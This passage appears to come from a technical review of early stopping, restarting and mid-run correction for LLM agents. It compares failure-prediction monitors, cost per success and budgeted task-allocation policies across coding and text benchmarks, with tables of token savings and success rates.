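| WebShop, Llama-3.2-3B | 2.8 | 24.7 | 1.1 | 13.6 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B | 8.3 | 54.9 | 3.8 | 41.5 |

Using the same minimum survival rate in all six rounds saved at most 8.3% of tokens. Early checks can save more, but in some settings the probe predicts poorly until the second or third round, so the search can omit them.

Average survival on the test tasks was within 0.024 of the target in every setting. For Qwen-2.5-7B on TextCraft, up to 12 of 20 random splits missed the target without the two-point margin, and at most four did with it.

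*E-valuator* (2025) uses a sequential hypothesis test to keep false aborts from accumulating, which controls the false alarm rate over the whole run. At each step, it combines all scores so far into one number and raises an alarm if that number exceeds a limit. For example, the number could be a likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the scores are in failed runs than in successful ones. By a standard result, at most 5% of successful runs would ever reach a ratio of 20, however many checks there are. This guarantee depends on accurate estimates of the likelihoods.

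FailFast, the text monitor of Wang and colleagues, saved less than the best of these probes, but on larger models and real coding tasks. These are the percentages of all tokens saved at a 5% limit on false aborts:

| Acting model | FailFast | AgentStop | Step count alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 15.7 | 10.2 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 20.4 | 12.5 | 11.4 |
| Gemma4-31B | 14.6 | 10.3 | 10.0 |
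| Gemini 3 Flash | 16.0 | Not applicable | 12.0 |

On Qwen3.5-9B, FailFast and step count caught the same share of failures. FailFast saved more because it raised its alarms earlier.

### The cost of each success

Token savings alone can mislead, because a rule that stops every run saves nearly everything. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StopLoss*, measure the cost per remaining success instead. If stopping avoids a share g of the execution cost, monitoring adds a share m, and the rule stops a share r of the successful runs, then

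new cost per success / old cost per success = (1 − g + m) / (1 − r).

The ratio is below 1 only if g > m + r. In the best TextCraft setting, g is 0.602 and r is about 0.10, so the cost per success falls by 56% before counting the cost of monitoring. In WebShop with Llama, the weakest setting in the table, it falls by 16%.

FailFast at the 5% limit also lowers the cost per success on Qwen3.6-27B by about 16%. At the 25% limit the reduction is about 33%, but successes drop from 333 to 253 out of 500 runs. Cost per success is the wrong measure if each success is worth much more than the cost of the run that produced it, because a loss of successes counts no more than a proportional increase in cost.

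Liang and colleagues trained a text monitor with an ensemble of five 7-billion-parameter models and compared it with prompted frontier models. Claude Opus 5 was the best at ranking failures in Claude Sonnet 4.6's SWE-bench Verified runs, with an AUROC of 0.747 among steps at similar accumulated cost. Stopping runs when it predicted failure avoided 16.0% of the execution cost, but the predictions cost 44.9% of the original total, so the cost per success rose by 34.7%.

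Their own monitor lowered the cost per success by 4.5% on GPT-5.6 Luna's runs of the same benchmark. That figure rests on few decisions, because the monitor stopped only about six of 119 failures and three of 306 successes. On a subset of the harder SWE-bench Pro, it lowered the cost per success by 24.2%, but the same threshold stopped 27.8% of the successful runs, up from 1.0% on the first benchmark. They had chosen that threshold to stop at most 5% of successes on a third dataset. Longer runs may explain part of the difference, because each additional check is another chance to stop a run that would have succeeded.

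An agent can also decide for itself when to give up. In *BAGEN* (2026), stopping whenever the acting model judged its task impossible saved 28–64% of the tokens in failed runs and lowered success rates by 1.6–4.2 percentage points. GPT-5.2 saved the most but also had the highest false-abort rate, at 6.6%. These savings are measured only on failed runs, so they look larger than savings measured over all runs.

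### Restarting a run

Restarting makes sense only if a new attempt, with the remaining budget, is more likely to succeed than the current one. A high risk of failure isn't enough to justify it, because the new attempt faces the same task and may be just as likely to fail.

In a method called RestartSmart, Wang and colleagues tried to improve the new attempt's chances by saving the code edits from the old one. After an alarm, the software finds the next edit, then waits until five steps pass without another to avoid saving half-finished work. The agent then restarts with an empty history and the original code. It can view, apply or remove the saved edits, and is told that they may be wrong.

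The alternative is a cold restart, which keeps nothing. The table shows the percentage of runs that solved the task, with the extra tokens relative to a single uninterrupted attempt in brackets:

| Acting model and limit on false aborts | No restarts | Cold restart | RestartSmart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, 10% | 48.2 | 50.8 (+12.1%) | 52.2 (+36.9%) |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 25% | 48.2 | 49.8 (+12.1%) | 52.0 (+39.2%) |
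| Qwen3.6-27B, 10% | 66.6 | 67.2 (+17.8%) | 69.8 (+30.3%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B, 25% | 66.6 | 66.8 (+18.2%) | 71.8 (+43.8%) |
| Gemma4-31B, 10% | 62.2 | 64.0 (+7.2%) | 65.2 (+20.5%) |
| Gemma4-31B, 25% | 62.2 | 63.6 (+9.8%) | 65.2 (+36.9%) |

The largest gain, on Qwen3.6-27B at the 25% limit, has a 95% confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.6 points. At that limit the monitor stopped 114 failing runs and 80 that would have succeeded. Cold restarts rescued 23 of the failures but lost 22 of the successes, for a net gain of one run. RestartSmart rescued 33 and lost seven, a net gain of 26.

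Of RestartSmart's 25 additional successes, 15 came from runs that would have succeeded if the monitor hadn't stopped them, and ten came from runs that would have failed. This is plausible, because a run that was about to succeed often leaves behind a nearly finished fix. A more accurate monitor would stop fewer of these runs, so the saved edits would help less.

The advantage over cold restarts was statistically significant on Qwen3.6-27B but not on either of the other two models individually. Wang and colleagues did not test other uses of the same extra tokens, such as a complete second attempt at some of the tasks.

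Their restarted runs received a fresh budget. Srinivasan and colleagues tested cold restarts in which both attempts shared one budget. They replayed recorded coding runs with a limit of 75,000 tokens per task. After 20,000 tokens, they restarted the half of the runs that looked worst, leaving each replacement 55,000 tokens to finish. In all four combinations of model and agent framework, restarting solved fewer tasks than letting every run continue. The smallest drop was 4.6 percentage points (from 46.15% to 41.53%), and the largest was 8.1 points (from 28.71% to 20.66%).

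Restarting the worst-scoring runs beat restarting random ones by up to 1.98 points in two of the four combinations, and did up to 0.66 points worse in the other two. Srinivasan and colleagues split these differences into the effect of which tasks were chosen and the effect of which attempts at a task were chosen. The choice of attempts contributed only −0.11 to +0.24 points. Where the predictor helped, it did so by restarting runs on hard tasks, few of which would have succeeded anyway. In 216 of all 224 combinations of settings, uninterrupted runs solved more tasks with fewer tokens.

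Whether restarting an agent helps can depend on where in the run it restarts. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) reports 240 real restarts from points where earlier measurements had shown restarting to be better than continuing. These restarts succeeded 39% of the time, compared with 26% for continuing, but a live monitor wouldn't have the measurements needed to find those points. Restarting where language-model judges located the error lowered expected success by 3 to 8 percentage points, partly because the judges often picked a step too late in the run.

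Whether to restart or resume also depends on how much work the agent has completed. *Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents* (2026) compares the two after a failure such as a broken tool call. With the main model, restarting used 22% less energy per successful goal after early failures, while resuming used 24% less after late ones. These failures had already happened, so the comparison doesn't include the effect of false alarms.

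### Correcting a run midway

A correction keeps the run going but changes what the agent does next. Vasudev and colleagues tested two kinds, which they applied when their monitor's predicted probability of failure exceeded 0.6. One undid the last action and let the agent try again, and the other added a warning to the agent's context. They allowed up to three corrections per run.

Let p be the share of runs that fail without corrections. Corrections rescue a share r of those runs and ruin a share d of the runs that would have succeeded. The success rate therefore changes by

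pr − (1 − p)d.

This is positive when pr + pd > d, or

p > d / (r + d).

In a pilot on 50 ALFWorld tasks with Qwen-3-8B, p was 0.89, r was 0.12 and d was 0.56. Corrections should help because p is above the threshold of 0.56 / 0.68 = 0.82. The expected change is 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56 = +0.045, or 4.5 points. If the agent failed only 40% of the time and the other two rates stayed the same, the change would be 0.4 × 0.12 − 0.6 × 0.56 = −0.288, a loss of almost 29 points.

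The condition follows from arithmetic, so it always holds for the runs used to calculate r and d. Using it to predict the outcome of new runs assumes that r and d will be similar there, and a small pilot estimates d poorly when successes are rare. The ALFWorld figures are consistent with 150 runs, of which only 16 succeeded without corrections, so d has a standard error of about 0.12.

The full experiment covered four versions, since Vasudev and colleagues tested both corrections with and without temperature scaling. The table gives the success rate without corrections, then the range over the four versions, in percent:

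| Acting model | HotPotQA | GAIA | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0; 49.7–54.7 | 18.9; 8.9–14.5 | 5.8; 6.9–8.6 |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3; 66.7–70.3 | 34.4; 23.3–31.1 | 14.7; 13.4–15.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0; 34.7–38.5 | 46.7; 12.2–16.7 | 16.1; 15.3–16.6 |

MiniMax-M2.1 lost 25.5–29.3 points on HotPotQA and 30.0–34.5 on GAIA. The largest gain on ALFWorld was 2.8 points, for Qwen-3-8B. Vasudev and colleagues write that no correction lowered success on ALFWorld, but their results include three decreases of up to 1.3 points. They also report a gain of 4.7 points from undoing actions, but that figure comes from the pilot, and the gain on all 202 tasks was at most 2.1 points.

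Their pooled counts of rescued and ruined runs are less reliable than these success rates. For GLM-4.7 on HotPotQA and GAIA, they list 58 rescued runs and 13 ruined ones, which would be a clear net gain, but no version beat the baseline on either benchmark.

Corrections did harm even though the monitor had a high AUROC. On HotPotQA, Qwen-3-8B succeeded in 57% of runs without corrections, 51% with corrections triggered by the monitor, and 49% with equally frequent corrections at random. Every run that failed because of corrections would otherwise have succeeded within its first two steps. In one example, the agent immediately answered a trivia question correctly, received three corrections and switched to a wrong answer. MiniMax-M2.1 often kept trying until it ran out of steps, and the share of its HotPotQA runs without an answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

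Vasudev and colleagues recommend making no corrections in the first two steps. This makes sense for agents that often succeed immediately, but waiting can also remove the benefit of corrections. On ALFWorld, Qwen-3-8B's success rate was 4.3% or 5.8% when it received only late corrections, no better than when it received none.

Even perfect prediction would have limited value on HotPotQA. Correcting only the runs that would otherwise fail would add 4.0–7.7 points. Running the agent twice and always picking the better result would add 6.7–11.0 points, but this needs about twice the compute and a perfect way to choose.

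More informative corrections have had mixed results. Wang and colleagues tested SWE-PRM, in which a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, diagnoses errors during the run and gives the agent specific feedback. The success rate rose by 4.2 points for Qwen3.5-9B and fell by 3.2 for Qwen3.6-27B, but neither change was statistically significant. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) reports a gain of 3.00 points over 300 runs from refreshing outdated observations only in selected cases. The method compared paired runs, with and without a refresh, to learn when refreshing helps, which a failure prediction alone does not show.

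### Choosing where to spend compute

A predictor that only recognises hard tasks is of little help in deciding which run to stop, but it can help decide which tasks to attempt. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested this by replaying recorded coding runs. At each decision, a policy picks a task and draws one of that task's recorded runs at random, and the tokens that run used are subtracted from a budget. The score is the number of different tasks solved before the budget runs out.

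One policy ranks tasks by another model's success rate divided by the average cost of a run. Another, called budgeted Thompson sampling, also learns from its own attempts:

1. For each task, start with a beta distribution over the agent's success rate. If another model solved the task in s of n runs, use Beta(1 + s, 1 + n − s).
2. Draw a possible success rate from each distribution and divide it by the task's average token cost.
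3. Attempt the task with the highest result.
4. If the attempt fails, update that task's distribution. If it succeeds, remove the task.

Suppose the policy draws a success probability of 0.85 for one task, and a run uses 50,000 tokens. That gives 17 expected successes per million tokens. For a second task it draws 0.40, but a run uses only 16,000 tokens, which gives 25. The policy attempts the second task, although it is harder. Because the draws are random, the policy also occasionally attempts tasks whose success probability is uncertain.

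With 2 million tokens, Thompson sampling solved 162.0 tasks with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, compared with 53.0 for attempting tasks in turn. The fixed ranking solved 166.6, and a policy that knew each task's true success rate solved 172.9. Thompson sampling and the fixed ranking both benefited because the two models' success rates on individual tasks were closely correlated (0.863). On SWE-rebench, where the other model and its agent framework were less similar, using that model's results led to fewer solved tasks than starting with no information (46.1 against 52.5).

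All of these policies used each task's average cost from the recorded runs. A developer would have to estimate that cost for new tasks, so the gains would probably be smaller.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested stopping attempts based on a behavioural predictor applied after five turns, using Laguna-XS.2 on 250 held-out tasks. Stopping alone solved 17.2 to 49.0 fewer tasks than allocation, depending on the budget, and did not beat attempting tasks in turn. Adding the predictor to Thompson sampling changed the number of tasks solved by −4.2 to −0.6, and every confidence interval included zero.

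In simulations of predictors with a chosen within-task AUROC, stopping runs predicted to fail began to help at an AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens and about 0.93 with 5 million. The real early predictors tested reached only 0.50–0.55. When the simulated errors fell mainly on harder tasks, the required AUROC rose to between 0.90 and 1.00. On SWE-rebench, even a perfect predictor did not help until the budget reached 25 million tokens.

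A tight budget probably raises the requirement because it is best spent on tasks the agent usually solves. Few of those runs fail, so stopping the failures early saves little, while each false abort throws away a likely success.

### Why the savings and the replay can both be right

Ruan and colleagues count the tokens saved when the agent attempts every task once, while Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues count the tasks solved within a fixed budget. A predictor that uses no information about individual runs can save many tokens without increasing the number of tasks solved within the budget.

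Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, with a 90% success rate on half of them and 10% on the other half. Each full run uses 100,000 tokens. A predictor separates the hard tasks from the easy ones perfectly but cannot distinguish successful from failed attempts at the same task, so its within-task AUROC is 0.5. It stops every run on a hard task after 20,000 tokens.

If the agent attempts each task once, stopping reduces the total from 10 million to 6 million tokens, and 45 of the 50 expected successes survive. That is a saving of 40% at 90% survival, in the same range as the TextCraft and WebShop results. With a fixed budget of 5 million tokens, the comparison looks different:

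| Policy | Tasks attempted | Expected tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 50 | 25 |
| Random order, with stopping | 83 | 37.5 |
| Easy tasks only | 50 | 45 |
| Easy tasks only, with stopping | 50 | 45 |

Stopping runs that are predicted to fail beats attempting tasks in a random order. Using the same knowledge to choose only easy tasks before the runs start is better still, because the agent never uses 20,000 tokens on a hard task, and it leaves the predictor with no hard runs to stop. In the replay, stopping did not even beat attempting tasks in turn, presumably because a real predictor separates hard tasks from easy ones much less reliably.

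The studies also differ in their agents and timing. Ruan and colleagues used small models in short text environments, where a failing run may be easier to recognise. They did not measure what could be gained by using the saved tokens for other attempts. FailFast waits for 20 steps before it can raise an alarm, whereas the replay stopped runs after five turns.

The right measure depends on whether the developer can choose the tasks. A developer with a backlog of software issues and a fixed budget can start with the issues the agent is most likely to solve. For a service that must attempt every request, stopping runs early may be the only way to save compute. The service should still test whether a prediction made from the request alone saves as much, since declining a request that would fail uses less compute than abandoning it halfway.
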